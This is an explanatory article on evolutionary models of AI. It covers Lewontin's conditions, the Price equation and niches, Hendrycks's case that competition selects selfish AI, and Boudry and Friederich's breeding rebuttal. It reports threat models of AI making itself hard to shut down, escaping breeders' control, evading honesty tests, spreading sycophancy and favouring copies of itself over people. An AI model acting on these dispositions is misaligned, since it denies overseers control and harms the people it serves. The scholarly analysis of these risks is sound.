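# Evolution and ecology as models of AI: niches, competition and survival among AI systems and the firms that build them

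## What natural selection and a niche are, and how they came to be applied to machines

Biologists, philosophers, economists and computer scientists have described artificial intelligence (AI) systems as populations that evolve. Developers release many AI systems that differ from one another, customers adopt some of them, and developers then copy, adapt or imitate the successful ones and retire the rest. Charles Darwin used a similar process to explain why living things fit their surroundings. If AI systems also evolve this way, then which systems people copy, and why, will affect what future systems are like, and the result may differ from what any single developer intends.

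### Lewontin's three conditions

The usual test for natural selection comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin, who reduced Darwin's argument to three principles in *The Units of Selection* (1970). Individuals in a population differ, different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates, and the success of parents correlates with the success of their offspring.

The last of these is slightly wrong, as the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith showed in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007). If tall individuals have more offspring than short ones, and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller even if height makes no difference to anyone's success from then on. Only the trait has to be heritable. Lewontin's later wording corrects this: variation (individuals differ), heredity (offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated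 individuals) and differential reproduction (some variants leave more offspring than others).

Lewontin required no particular mechanism of inheritance, so culture would do as well as genes. He did not require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can eat still undergo selection if one divides faster. By the same reasoning, selection can change the mix of AI products even during a boom in which every product finds users. Godfrey-Smith does not require variation to be random. He holds that selection can act on changes that someone made on purpose, though it may then explain less of the outcome. Much of the later argument depends on that qualification, because engineers usually change AI systems on purpose.

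Natural selection also does not require living things. Lewontin describes test-tube experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues in which strands of RNA, supplied with building blocks and a copying enzyme, multiplied with occasional errors. When the experimenters added a substance that slows copying, a mutant strand doubled every 2.0 minutes while the original took 4.1. Without the substance, both doubled every minute. Biologists use the word fitness for the expected number of copies that a variant leaves. The word does not imply merit, since the mutant was fitter than the original only when the substance was present.

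How fast a type of organism multiplies depends on how soon its members reproduce as well as how many offspring they leave. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types that both reproduce by splitting in two, one after a day and the other after two days. Every individual leaves two offspring, but the faster type doubles daily while the slower one grows by a factor of about 1.4 a day. Copies that cannot reproduce should not count, which is why the artificial-life researcher Arend Hintze, in *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), defines fitness as the mean number of viable offspring.

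### Models, agents and firms as populations

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is a file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which determine the text the model produces. Models vary in design, size and training data. Developers can fine-tune an existing model by training it further on a smaller body of material, which changes the weights but preserves much of what the model learned. The result is a descendant that resembles the original. A base model and all the models made from it form a lineage. The number of descendants may range from none for a neglected base model to many for a popular one.

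Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, defines heredity broadly. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that even a model trained from scratch inherits something, because developers reuse the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. Hintze describes the opposite extreme, in which inheritance is perfect. A computer copies a weight file exactly, so the copies have no differences for selection to act on. A model that only duplicated itself from server to server would spread without evolving until someone or something altered the copies.

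An AI agent is a model given instructions and tools so that it can act over many steps. The instructions are often in a system prompt, which the model receives before each task or message. The conditions for natural selection are easy enough to meet with agents that researchers have done so deliberately. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had twenty agents answer arithmetic problems for pay. All twenty ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. When an agent went bankrupt, the program replaced it with one whose prompt was a reworded copy of that of one of the five most profitable survivors. For comparison, the researchers ran a version without payments, in which the program removed two agents at random each round and copied the prompts of others picked at random. Prompts still varied and were still passed on, but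 a good prompt no longer helped an agent survive.

Firms fit the model of natural selection more loosely. AI companies differ in their products, methods and money, each resembles itself from one year to the next, and some grow while others fail. Economists have treated such competition as an evolutionary process for decades; Pilgrim and colleagues cite the work of Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter from the 1980s. But companies rarely have offspring in any plain sense. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich class empires and human societies, which grow at different rates without clearly reproducing, as marginal cases of natural selection, and companies look much the same. Companies also borrow ideas from their rivals, so traits can pass between lineages, which biologists call horizontal transfer. Hendrycks would reply that natural selection requires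 only similarity from one version to the next, not reproduction. Firms easily meet that standard, but because it is so loose, meeting it tells us less.

Anyone who applies the conditions therefore has to name a unit of selection, the thing that people or processes copy or discard. It could be a set of weights, a system prompt, a whole agent set-up, a product or a company. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* explains, philosophers of biology distinguish a replicator, which passes on its structure in copies, from an interactor, which interacts as a whole with its environment and thrives or fails there. In the arithmetic market, the interactor was the working agent with its bank balance, and the replicator was a few lines of text.

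Selection can favour different variants depending on the unit it acts on. In Lewontin's example, the mould *Aspergillus*, a mutant particle outgrows the normal one inside the organism, so selection among particles favours the mutant. But an organism left with only the mutant kind dies, so selection among organisms favours the normal form. Similarly, an AI sales agent could spread through a company by winning every internal contest for deployment while driving away the company's customers.

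### The Price equation

Around 1970 George Price, a former chemist and science journalist who had taken up evolutionary theory in London, found a way to write down any evolutionary change as a sum of two parts. In the notation of Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, slightly simplified, it reads:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is any measurable trait, and Δz̄ is the change in its average from one generation to the next. Relative fitness, w, is the number of copies an individual leaves divided by the population's average. The selection term, Cov(w, z), is the covariance of fitness and trait, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. The transmission term, E(w Δz), is the average difference between copies and their source, weighted by the source's fitness. The average trait changes because some individuals leave more copies than others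 and because copies differ from their source.

Suppose companies have deployed 100 AI agents for the same job. Fifty are pushy and press customers to agree, and the other fifty are cautious and stop to ask. In the next round of deployments, each pushy agent leaves 1.2 copies on average and each cautious one leaves 1.0. That makes 60 pushy agents and 50 cautious ones, so the pushy share rises from 50% to 54.5%. To get the same result from the equation, let z be 1 for a pushy agent and 0 for a cautious one, so that the average of z is the pushy share. Average fitness is 1.1 copies, so relative fitness is about 1.09 for pushy agents and 0.91 for cautious ones. The covariance between relative fitness and z is about 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points. The transmission term is zero because every copy matches its source.

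If the developers now find 10% of the pushy copies and make them cautious, six of the 60 change, which leaves 54 pushy agents out of 110, or 49.1%. Selection still adds 4.5 points to the pushy share, but the transmission term is now 0.5 × 1.09 × (−0.1), or about −5.5 points, so the share falls by about 0.9 points overall. Selection and deliberate correction nearly cancel, so someone who looked only at the shares might conclude that no selection was going on. If the developers eased off on these corrections, the pushy share would start to rise in the next round.

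If the rates stay fixed and 10% of pushy agents are corrected each round, their share falls to 40% and stays there, because at that level their advantage in copying exactly offsets the losses to correction. To eliminate them, the developers would have to convert more than one pushy copy in six each round. Biologists often encounter this kind of balance. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011), an earlier paper in Steven Frank's series on the theory of selection, derives the level of variation at which selection and changes in transmission balance.

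The assumption of fixed rates mattered there, and critics of the Price equation have a point that bears on it. Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield complain that the equation is a mathematical tautology, and van Veelen and colleagues liken it to a footballer's advice that the way to win is to score more goals than the other side. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, accepts that the equation is a tautology but rejects the complaint. He replies that it is one exact way of rewriting the total change, and that it is useful because it separates selection from everything else. He also grants that in its most general form it lacks the information to follow a population through several rounds. Gardner defends the footballer's advice because it is exactly what a child who has never seen the game needs to know.

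Both parties seem right in the debate about AI. The Price equation does show, as Hendrycks argues, that Darwin's logic extends beyond biology, but it doesn't support any claim about which traits will spread. The figure of 1.2 copies for a pushy agent and the 10% both have to come from market data or an experiment.

### Niches, and who does the selecting

A niche is the set of conditions and resources in which a population can maintain itself. A woodpecker's niche includes insects in dead wood and trunks soft enough to nest in. The niche of a small language model that runs on a phone would include a few gigabytes of memory, a tolerable drain on the battery, and users who want answers without a network connection. A giant model needs data centres and customers who will pay for them. In ecology, the rule of competitive exclusion, which Hintze cites from a 1960 paper by Garrett Hardin, holds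 that two species cannot stably share one niche. Whether two AI models share a niche depends on how finely the market is divided. Hintze thinks nobody can yet say whether AI systems and people occupy the same one.

Niches also change, and their occupants can help create them. Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example. Microsoft sustained Internet Explorer partly by making certain websites depend on it and by preventing users from removing it. As web technology changed, pages stopped working properly in the browser and users left. In 2022 Microsoft retired it in favour of its other browser, Edge, which is built on the same technology as its rival Chrome. The unit of selection matters here too, because the product died out while its maker survived by adopting a competitor's traits.

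Darwin drew the idea of natural selection from the work of farmers and pigeon fanciers. Breeders choose which animals will have young, and over generations the stock changes to suit the breeders. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) retells his argument that nature does the selecting in the wild. Darwin wrote in *On the Origin of Species* (1859) that people select for their own good, while nature selects only for the good of the creature itself. Breeding also works much faster than natural selection, and *The Beginning and the End* (2013) cites the variety of dogs as evidence of the power of breeding.

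Cows have traits that suit farmers because farmers decided which cows would calve. Biologists have little theoretical use for the distinction between this artificial selection and natural selection, according to Godfrey-Smith, because animals' choices also play a part in many cases of natural selection. For AI, though, it may be the most important distinction. *Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 paper by two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry), applies it to machines. In the paper's "breeder" scenarios people set the criteria and control reproduction, while in its "ecosystem" scenarios selection arises from an open environment that nobody controls. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* matches these with the older terms domestication and going feral.

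### From Samuel Butler to the AI firms

People began to apply Darwin's ideas to machines soon after reading him. In June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* by Samuel Butler, later a novelist, who signed it "Cellarius". Half in jest, Butler proposed that someone should classify machines into genera and species, trace their descent from the lever, and show how usefulness to people had done for them what natural selection did for animals and plants. He thought watches might one day drive clocks to extinction.

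Butler also saw that the comparison was imperfect, because machines could not reproduce without human help. He expected this to protect us for a while, since machines would need us as we need our livestock. But he also thought people would give machines the means to reproduce if they could, because doing so was in their interest. His letter ends by calling for the destruction of every machine. Boudry and Friederich remark that many early forecasts of this kind mistakenly treated evolution as progress towards perfection, with machines as the next step, but Butler's point about incentives does not depend on that mistake.

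Computers made it possible to watch machines evolve. Around 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a miniature world in a computer's memory, and put in it a single 80-instruction program that only copied itself. The system introduced random errors and deleted the oldest and most faulty programs when memory filled up. Ray did not score the programs or set them a goal. He soon found parasites that he had not written. These 45-instruction programs had lost the copying routine and reproduced by running their neighbours' routine instead.

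Tierra's programs copy themselves, unlike the candidates in the genetic algorithms that engineers use to improve, say, a bus timetable. In those algorithms an outside program scores the candidates and copies the best, and as Hintze observes, a timetable cannot replicate itself. Later researchers have built less and less in beforehand. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026), the experimenters did not supply a self-copying ancestor, so self-replication had to emerge among the programs. These programs reached the same abilities from a wider range of ancestors than those in a version with built-in reproduction.

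Hintze made the language model itself the replicator. He started with a 1,791-byte text that is both a computer program and the training data for a new model. When run, the program trains a small model to recite the text, and the model's output, including any errors, becomes the program for the next generation. He followed one lineage for three generations and sampled 20 offspring in each. Between 14 and 15 were exact copies, and every error in the others was fatal, because nearly any change breaks working code. When he padded the text with comments that the computer ignores, a harmless error survived, and all 20 of the mutant's offspring inherited it. The result establishes that a language model can meet Lewontin's conditions by itself. But these models had about 1.2 million weights and could only recite the text, so the result provides little evidence about the large commercial models,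 which cost far more to train.

In a 1991 essay on artificial life, Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin argued that control over the evolution of artificial organisms could pass from people to the organisms themselves. Evolution would then run much faster, they argued, because design would replace random variation and organisms would pass on acquired traits directly. Lo and Zhao revisit that forecast in light of current AI systems in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026). They begin with OpenAI's use of roughly 10,000 AI agents on the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid mechanics. The agents tried many approaches, shared what they found, built on the promising attempts and reached a solution in about 88 hours.

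By 2023, when several companies were racing to sell language models, the idea had also acquired an economic side that Butler's and Ray's versions did not depend on. Hendrycks argued that year that competition among corporations and among militaries would determine which AI systems were selected. His is one of three main views in the debate. He expects competition to favour AI systems that are selfish in the evolutionary sense, meaning that they promote their own survival and copying at others' expense, whether or not they have any motive. Boudry and Friederich answer that people decide which systems to copy, so AI will evolve as livestock did unless it escapes and breeds on its own. The third view is older, and Mark Miller and Eric Drexler worked it out in the 1980s for programs that trade with one another. It holds that a market with secure property and contracts rewards those who serve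 others and can keep even self-interested software cooperating.

The camps agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Boudry accepts that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a grave threat, as *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) acknowledges, but disputes how close it is. The camps disagree about whether AI systems inherit traits in anything like the way organisms do, given that engineers can redesign a model outright and rivals can borrow the result. They also disagree about how strongly markets select, and whether markets leave room for many models or only a handful. In the example of the hundred agents above, they disagree about whether pushy agents would leave 1.2 copies each while cautious ones leave 1.0, and whether developers will remain able and willing to correct the agents.

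## The view that competition will make AI systems selfish

Pushy sales agents will outnumber cautious ones only if pushiness leads to more copies being made. Hendrycks gives the fullest argument that it will, and that worse traits will spread for the same reason. He claims that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and that it may come to shape AI systems more than their designers do. If both claims are true, the most influential AI systems of the future will probably be selfish, even if no developer wanted that and no AI system intends it.

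### What Hendrycks means by selfish

His examples come from animals. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite of cattle, first infects an ant and makes it climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to swallow it. Male lions kill cubs fathered by rivals because the mother will then mate sooner, and these killings account for about a quarter of cub deaths. The genes of more violent lions would soon outcompete a gene that made a lion care for every cub. Both animals are selfish in the evolutionary sense because they spread their own hereditary information at others' expense.

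By this standard, a worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is also selfish, or at least her genes are, because the relatives she saves share many of them. An AI system would count as selfish if it helped other AI systems but not people, or if it took over a task and left a person out of work. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, adds systems that help engineers build more intelligent successors that people understand less well. The category includes ordinary labour-saving software as well as deliberate deception. The claim that AI will become selfish is therefore easier to defend than it sounds, and we can learn little about the severe cases from evidence for the mild ones.

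### From competition to selfish agents

AI systems vary, resemble their predecessors and spread at different rates, so natural selection applies to them. Hendrycks expects the variety to last because an army, a bank and a household want different things from an AI system, and because a group of different models usually makes better predictions than any one of them. He also describes an alternative that he thinks is highly improbable, in which one trustworthy laboratory discovers how to build human-level AI and dominates the field as Google dominates search, so that its researchers' good intentions shape nearly every system.

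The argument so far applies standard evolutionary theory to a new population. Hendrycks treats the intensity of selection as the only open question, but the theory, like the Price equation, doesn't determine the direction of selection either.

To predict which traits competition will favor in AI systems, Hendrycks looks at the pressures on companies and armies. A company might ask an AI system to write advertisements from detailed briefs. After a year of good results, a manager finds it quicker to ask for a new campaign based on whatever worked before. Checks that have found nothing wrong for months start to look like a waste of money, so the company drops them. To follow vaguer instructions, the system also needs more access, perhaps to bank accounts or other AI systems, or the power to hire and fire. A firm that refuses to hand over these decisions loses business to firms that do, and Hendrycks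 expects countries to face the same choice.

The agents that receive this freedom will differ in what they refuse to do. One company might tell its agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and a few things more, so it will sometimes succeed where the first has to give up. Hendrycks concludes that agents with weaker constraints will generally do better. This reasoning holds for a single task if the agent uses its extra options well, but it can fail over repeated dealings because customers may prefer an agent that clearly cannot cheat them.

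His argument about self-preservation needs fewer assumptions. A company might have two AI systems that do the same work equally well. Staff can switch one off with a click, while the other is part of so many daily operations that removing it would stop the business for a week. When the company cuts its budget, it drops the one that is easier to remove. A clever system might make itself hard to remove by arguing that an off switch makes it less reliable, but a system can survive this way without trying to. Banks still run some very old software, which has no goals of its own, for much the same reason.

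People also copy systems that merely seem useful. In training, people reward answers that they believe to be true, so a model that repeats their errors can score better than one that corrects them. Hendrycks expects this to encourage sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) also predicts sycophancy, though it takes the opposite side of the debate. It accepts that natural selection promotes selfishness but holds that AI is selected for usefulness, which makes it submissive, with no urge to dominate. It also links sycophantic chatbots to users who became paranoid or psychotic, or killed themselves, after a chatbot encouraged their delusions. If that is right, competition can spread a dangerous trait without making AI systems want power.

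Hendrycks argues that competition already erodes safety, because AI systems have repeatedly given way to ones that perform better but are harder to understand. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, a later program that learned by playing against itself, could easily have beaten Deep Blue, but people could not inspect its reasoning in the same way. Large language models are even harder to understand, and their developers discovered some of their abilities only after release.

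Developers gave up transparency because the opaque methods worked far better, so this history is a weak guide to deception or power-seeking. It does not show that the less safe of two equally capable systems spreads. Hendrycks grants that companies have some commercial reasons to make their models safer, but judges that the desire for performance outweighs them. His judgment is about markets, so evidence from biology cannot settle whether it is right.

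In an appendix, Hendrycks responds to the objection that people breed AI as they breed livestock, which Boudry and Friederich later pressed. He answers that the breeders' choice is mostly nominal. A manager who picks the most competitive agent because rivals will do the same is doing what competition requires, and on this view nearly all industrial AI development already happens by natural selection. If one developer removes a selfish trait and its system performs worse as a result, another developer can leave the trait in and overtake the first.

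### Kinship

Many organisms also behave altruistically. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for group members that have failed to feed, and in some chain-forming bacteria about one cell in ten kills itself to supply the rest with nitrogen. Hendrycks therefore has to show that whatever produces this altruism will not protect people from AI.

One cause is kinship. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in 1964 when natural selection should favour helping a relative:

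rb > c

Here c is the number of offspring that the helper gives up and b is the number that the recipient gains. Relatedness, r, measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the helper's version of a gene. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. Suppose a gene makes an animal give up one offspring so that a full sibling can have three more. Then rb is 1.5, which is more than c, so the gene spreads. If the recipient is a first cousin instead, rb is only 0.375 and the gene becomes rarer.

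Hendrycks states this rule backwards, writing that the ratio of cost to benefit must be greater than relatedness, when it must be smaller. His conclusion still holds. A person carries no copy of whatever in an AI system's weights or prompt makes it helpful, so r is zero, and kin selection cannot favor helping people at a cost to the AI system, however large the benefit to them. He adds that we are more closely related to cows than to AI systems, and that we would not like AI systems to treat us as we treat cows. That comparison is less apt, because Hamilton's r does not measure how much DNA two species share.

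Two agents that run on the same weights have a relatedness close to 1 when they compete with agents based on other models. Under Hamilton's rule, selection could then favour one helping the other whenever the help benefits the recipient more than it harms the helper. Hendrycks concludes that kin selection would make AI systems nepotistic, which would be worse for people than no kin selection at all. Hamilton's rule is established biology, but applying it to AI is conjecture, because copies of a model would have to be able to increase one another's numbers, and people currently make most decisions about how many copies to run.

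He reaches a similar conclusion about group selection, the idea that cooperative groups outcompete quarrelsome ones. Darwin thought that a tribe whose members sacrificed themselves for the common good would defeat most other tribes. But chimpanzees that cooperate within their own troop attack other troops without mercy. People would benefit from group selection only if they belonged to a group that needed them. If they added nothing to it, a group made up entirely of AI systems would do better.

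### Reciprocity

Unrelated animals can still help one another if the favour is returned, either by the recipient or by others who have seen them help. Hendrycks thinks this might keep AI systems cooperating with people while they are about as capable as we are. Once they are more capable, in his view, they would gain little from cooperating with us, much as we gain little from cooperating with ravens, and would exchange favours among themselves.

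Butler had expected machines to treat us kindly for as long as they depended on us. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, use a mathematical model to show that dependence alone is not enough to favor helpful AI systems. Suppose one lineage of AI systems uses some of its resources to help people, and the people prosper. If they then support every lineage equally, the helpful one loses ground because it has used its resources to produce a benefit that its rivals share. Helping gives a lineage an advantage only if people direct their support to the lineages that helped.

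In the model, people can favor helpful instances after breakdowns. Instances from one lineage share weights and computers, so a single fault may disable most of them at once, and people then choose which to restore. Helpfulness can therefore work as insurance. In an invented example, a self-directed instance leaves 2 copies in nine rounds out of ten, and a helpful one leaves 1.5. In the tenth round a fault strikes, and self-directed instances leave 0.1 copies on average, while helpful ones leave 0.8 because people prefer to restore them.

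Over the ten rounds, a fully self-directed lineage grows about 51-fold, a fully helpful one about 31-fold, and one in which 27% of instances are helpful about 79-fold. The mixed lineage grows slightly less than the self-directed one in ordinary rounds but loses far less when the fault strikes. Natural selection in the model favours whichever mixture compounds fastest, so some helpfulness can spread even though it reduces immediate copying and no AI system in the model cares about people.

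The insurance works only under two conditions. First, people must be able to tell helpful systems from self-directed ones with some minimum accuracy, because otherwise both get restored and only the helpful ones have given anything up. When people can also give extra rewards, Lo and Zhao derive a condition like Hamilton's rule in which this accuracy plays a role similar to relatedness. In both cases, selection for helping depends on how reliably its benefits reach others that carry the same trait. Second, the AI systems must not be able to repair themselves too easily. Past a certain level of self-repair, selection favours no helpfulness at all, even if people judge perfectly.

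Both conditions can weaken. AI lineages may devote resources to repairing themselves, or become so numerous that each gets too little human support to matter. Judging AI systems also takes effort, and if everyone shares the benefit, each person does better by leaving the work to others. Even if AI systems remain somewhat helpful, they may not help enough for people to survive. But if AI systems cannot restore themselves at all, then under the model's assumptions they cannot drive people to extinction, because a shrinking human population leaves them vulnerable to every fault and their own numbers fall. Hendrycks's pessimism about reciprocity therefore seems well founded for AI that can maintain itself, but premature for AI that still depends on people to restart it.

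### Two states run by AI

*Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, a November 2023 opinion article in Scientific American, imagines the end of that dependence. In its scenario, AI runs two countries whose people no longer contribute anything significant to the economy. One country devotes itself to its citizens' pleasure. The other spends less on its people and more on resources and technology, and grows stronger. It might take over the first country, and may eventually dispense with its own people as well. The article concludes that people should try to stay economically useful.

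The example assumes that people have become a pure cost, which is the hardest step to establish. It also leaves out how long the difference in growth would take to matter. If the generous country grew by 4% a year and the frugal one by 5%, the frugal one would take about 72 years to double in size relative to the other, which leaves time for treaties, alliances or a change of policy. There would be less time if growth were much faster or human comfort cost much more. According to the article, a more immediate danger will probably come from hybrids, such as a company with a human owner and machine-run operations, because people already have the desire to dominate that AI may lack.

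Hendrycks argues that the hope that more intelligent AI systems will also be more moral, and so will spare people, rests on three assumptions. There must be moral truths that reasoning can discover, those truths must be good for people when AI systems apply them, and the systems must act on what they know. He thinks the second assumption is especially uncertain. A powerful system that set out to maximise total pleasure might decide that people use too much space and energy and replace them with AI. Biology can't settle whether these assumptions are true, and Hendrycks argues only that nobody should stake the future on all three.

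### Evolvable AI

Müller and colleagues give a similar warning in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can undergo Darwinian evolution, and they think such systems may soon emerge from current work on generative models, agents and robots. Much of the debate on AI risk concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across all cognitive tasks. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they suggest that a more critical milestone may be the point after which AI can evolve greater complexity.

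A system does not have to be intelligent to be dangerous in this way. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's account of the work, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, gives the example of the rabies virus, which has no brain yet evolved to manipulate the mammals it infects. The example is sound biology and shows that manipulation does not require intelligence. However, the virus evolved this ability over a long history of infection and reproduction, and AI systems have no comparable history of living off people.

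The authors expect AI to evolve faster than organisms, partly because AI systems can inherit what their predecessors learned and can change by design, as Farmer and Belin argued in 1991. Engineers, or AI systems themselves, can also combine parts that arose separately, such as one system's memory and another's tools, whereas animals can usually mix genes only within their own species. They can also borrow code from an unrelated project, which Open Forum compares to the way bacteria pick up genes from one another.

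Developers already do all these things, so the speed is less speculative than other parts of the case. But speed does not determine whether AI systems become selfish, and a company could use the same methods to spread a safety improvement through its whole product range in a day. The mathematics also needs work before it can predict where such evolution leads. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) describes a first attempt to adapt the standard theory to systems that design their own descendants.

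### What a "major transition" is

*Evolvable AI* warns in its subtitle of a new major transition in evolution. The phrase comes from John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, who is also an author of the paper. They used it in the 1990s for a few events that changed how living things store and pass on information. In these events, separate genes joined into chromosomes, single cells gave rise to bodies made of many cells, and some insects formed colonies in which most members never breed. Open Forum counts seven or eight such events in nearly four billion years.

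In many of these cases, things that used to reproduce independently became parts of a larger individual that reproduces as a whole. A liver cell can divide, but its genes reach the next generation only if the body has children. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* therefore distinguishes changes in how information is stored and transmitted from changes that also create a new, higher-level unit of selection.

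The distinction matters because Szathmáry warns of a transition in which AI would "replace or at least dominate humans". Inheritance through weights and code could well count as a new way to store and pass on information. But replacement would not merge people and AI into a larger individual, and domination would do so only if the two came to reproduce as one unit. We can therefore infer from past transitions that the way evolution works occasionally changes, but not how likely AI is to cause another such change or that people would lose by it.

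### How breeders could lose control

In the ecosystem scenario, nobody decides which AI systems reproduce. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research describes the concern that, because AI systems and people depend on some of the same resources, an efficient self-replicator will sooner or later divert what people need to live. Any population that keeps doubling will eventually run short of something. Whether the shortage would affect people depends on how much their niche overlaps with that of the AI systems, and Scientific American notes that machines have no use for oxygen or food. They would need electricity and land, but would first have to obtain power, chips and repairs without people's consent.

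Müller and colleagues argue that keeping reproduction in human hands would not reliably prevent this, because unless control is perfect, it will select most strongly for whatever enables escape from it. Bacteria are the standard example. Suppose one bacterium in a million resists an antibiotic, and a dose kills 99.99% of the others. About 100 ordinary bacteria survive alongside the resistant one. If they multiply back to a million and receive a second dose, about 99% of the survivors will be resistant. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), which rejects the alarm about AI, grants the general point and cites smallpox as a rare case of an infectious disease that people have eradicated. However, the bacteria became dangerous because the survivors multiplied, and an AI system that evades one inspection but cannot copy itself has gained much less.

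The most original argument for this view concerns selective breeding that works as intended. Farmers have bred cattle for traits such as milk, and a cow that gives more milk is no better at escaping, so the farmer still controls which cows breed. AI developers select for high scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of ability, and so for intelligence, which could also help a system deceive its developers or escape. Each success in breeding would then make the next round harder to control.

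This is a claim about correlated traits, meaning traits that change together. Suppose a developer tests 100 candidate models, 20 of which would resist correction if they could. The developer keeps the 50 with the best scores and makes two copies of each. If resistance is unrelated to the scores, the developer keeps about 10 resistant models, and their share stays at about 20%. If cleverer models are more often resistant, so that 15 of the 20 finish in the top half, the share rises to 30%, although the developer never selected for resistance. If cleverer models are more cooperative, the share falls below 20%.

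Animal breeders know such side effects well. In AI, they depend on the direction and size of the correlation between traits. More intelligent systems are probably more able to escape. Whether they are also more inclined to try depends on what else developers select for, since a developer could score candidates on honesty as well as ability. The authors expect both the ability and the inclination to escape to increase.

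Scoring AI systems for honesty can easily miss rare failures, as Müller and colleagues observe in their reply to Boudry, because developers mostly have to judge complex systems by what they do, as a breeder judges an animal by its looks and behaviour. If a model did something disastrous once in a million uses, a trial of 100,000 uses would have about a 90% chance of revealing no problem, but a hundred million uses after release would produce about a hundred disasters.

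## The view that AI systems are bred by people, as dogs were

In *The Selfish Machine?*, published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025, Boudry and Friederich think that AI development has more in common with dog breeding than with life in the wild. They accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, but deny that selfishness follows, because dog breeding meets those conditions too. Breeders judged dogs by looks and behaviour for thousands of years without knowing how the traits they wanted came about, yet many breeds are gentle.

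### How Darwinian AI development is

Boudry and Friederich compare evolving populations using a scheme borrowed from Godfrey-Smith, who calls it Darwinian spaces. Each dimension of the space is a feature that matters to natural selection, and each population has a position along it. Paradigm cases of evolution by natural selection lie near one corner, while marginal cases, such as slime moulds, lie further from it.

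One dimension is the accuracy of copying, which has to be high but not perfect. The machinery that copies DNA makes about one error in 100,000 letters, and in animals and plants, proofreading and repair reduce that to at most about one in ten billion. Since computers copy weights almost perfectly, Boudry and Friederich ask where variation among AI models will come from. They complain that Hendrycks never makes clear whether he expects it to come from copying errors or from designers, or whether he expects small steps or large ones. They class most computer viruses as marginal cases because the viruses multiply without varying.

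Another dimension is the smoothness of the fitness landscape, an imaginary map on which height stands for reproductive success. On a smooth landscape, a small change to a design makes a small difference to its success, so a population can climb step by step. On a rugged landscape, a small change is often fatal. Where AI falls depends on what is being selected. Almost any change broke Hintze's self-training program, but the system prompts in the arithmetic market of Pilgrim and colleagues kept working despite constant rewording. The experiment produced 1,751 evolved prompts, and every agent still submitted an answer in every round. AI developers can also design a new system from scratch, which lets them jump to a distant part of the map instead of climbing step by step.

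Natural selection also works better when success depends on an individual's own characteristics rather than on luck or circumstance. An AI model may spread because its maker already sells office software to most of the customers, in which case we can learn little about the model from its success.

Godfrey-Smith's paradigm cases inherit vertically, from a few parents, so their family tree branches neatly. AI developers also copy ideas from competitors and open projects, which tangles the branches. Boudry and Friederich conclude that natural selection "loses traction" as this borrowing increases. That seems too strong, because bacteria are among the most formidable evolvers we know and, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge, exchange genes across lineages all the time. Horizontal transfer makes it harder to tell which lineage is winning, but a harmful trait can spread that way as easily as a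 useful one.

Guidance is the dimension that matters most to Boudry and Friederich's argument, and it can apply to variation, selection or both. An aircraft designer who understands some aerodynamics guides variation by changing a wing in ways they expect to help. A traditional dog breeder can't choose the mutations but guides selection by choosing which puppies will later breed. AI developers guide both. Boudry and Friederich consider guided selection more important, because an intelligent selector can steer even random variation towards a chosen goal.

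### Why it matters who selects

Lewontin's conditions for evolution do not specify who or what decides which variants reproduce. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using this broad definition to establish that AI will evolve, then predicting its character from how evolution works when nobody chooses the variants. Biologists can usually ignore whether anyone is choosing, as Hendrycks did, but Boudry and Friederich think it is crucial to predicting AI's temperament.

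They are right that selfish AI doesn't follow from Lewontin's conditions alone. But Hendrycks also argues that managers under competitive pressure have little real choice about which agents to use, and distinguishing between kinds of selection doesn't answer that argument. Whether he is right depends on what managers and customers actually reward.

Boudry and Friederich extend their argument to AI systems that design their own successors. Because such systems would plan ahead, Boudry and Friederich see no reason to expect their evolution to be blinder than breeding. The argument is weaker here, because foresight in design guides variation but not selection. If a hundred AI systems each planned their successors carefully while competing for the same computers, nobody would be choosing which lineage grew, just as nobody plans which companies survive even though each company plans. Selection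 would stop being blind only if one system, or a group acting together, controlled the computers. Boudry and Friederich accept that such a takeover could be disastrous, but they do not count it as a Darwinian disaster.

### Dogs, bed bugs and the meaning of "domestic"

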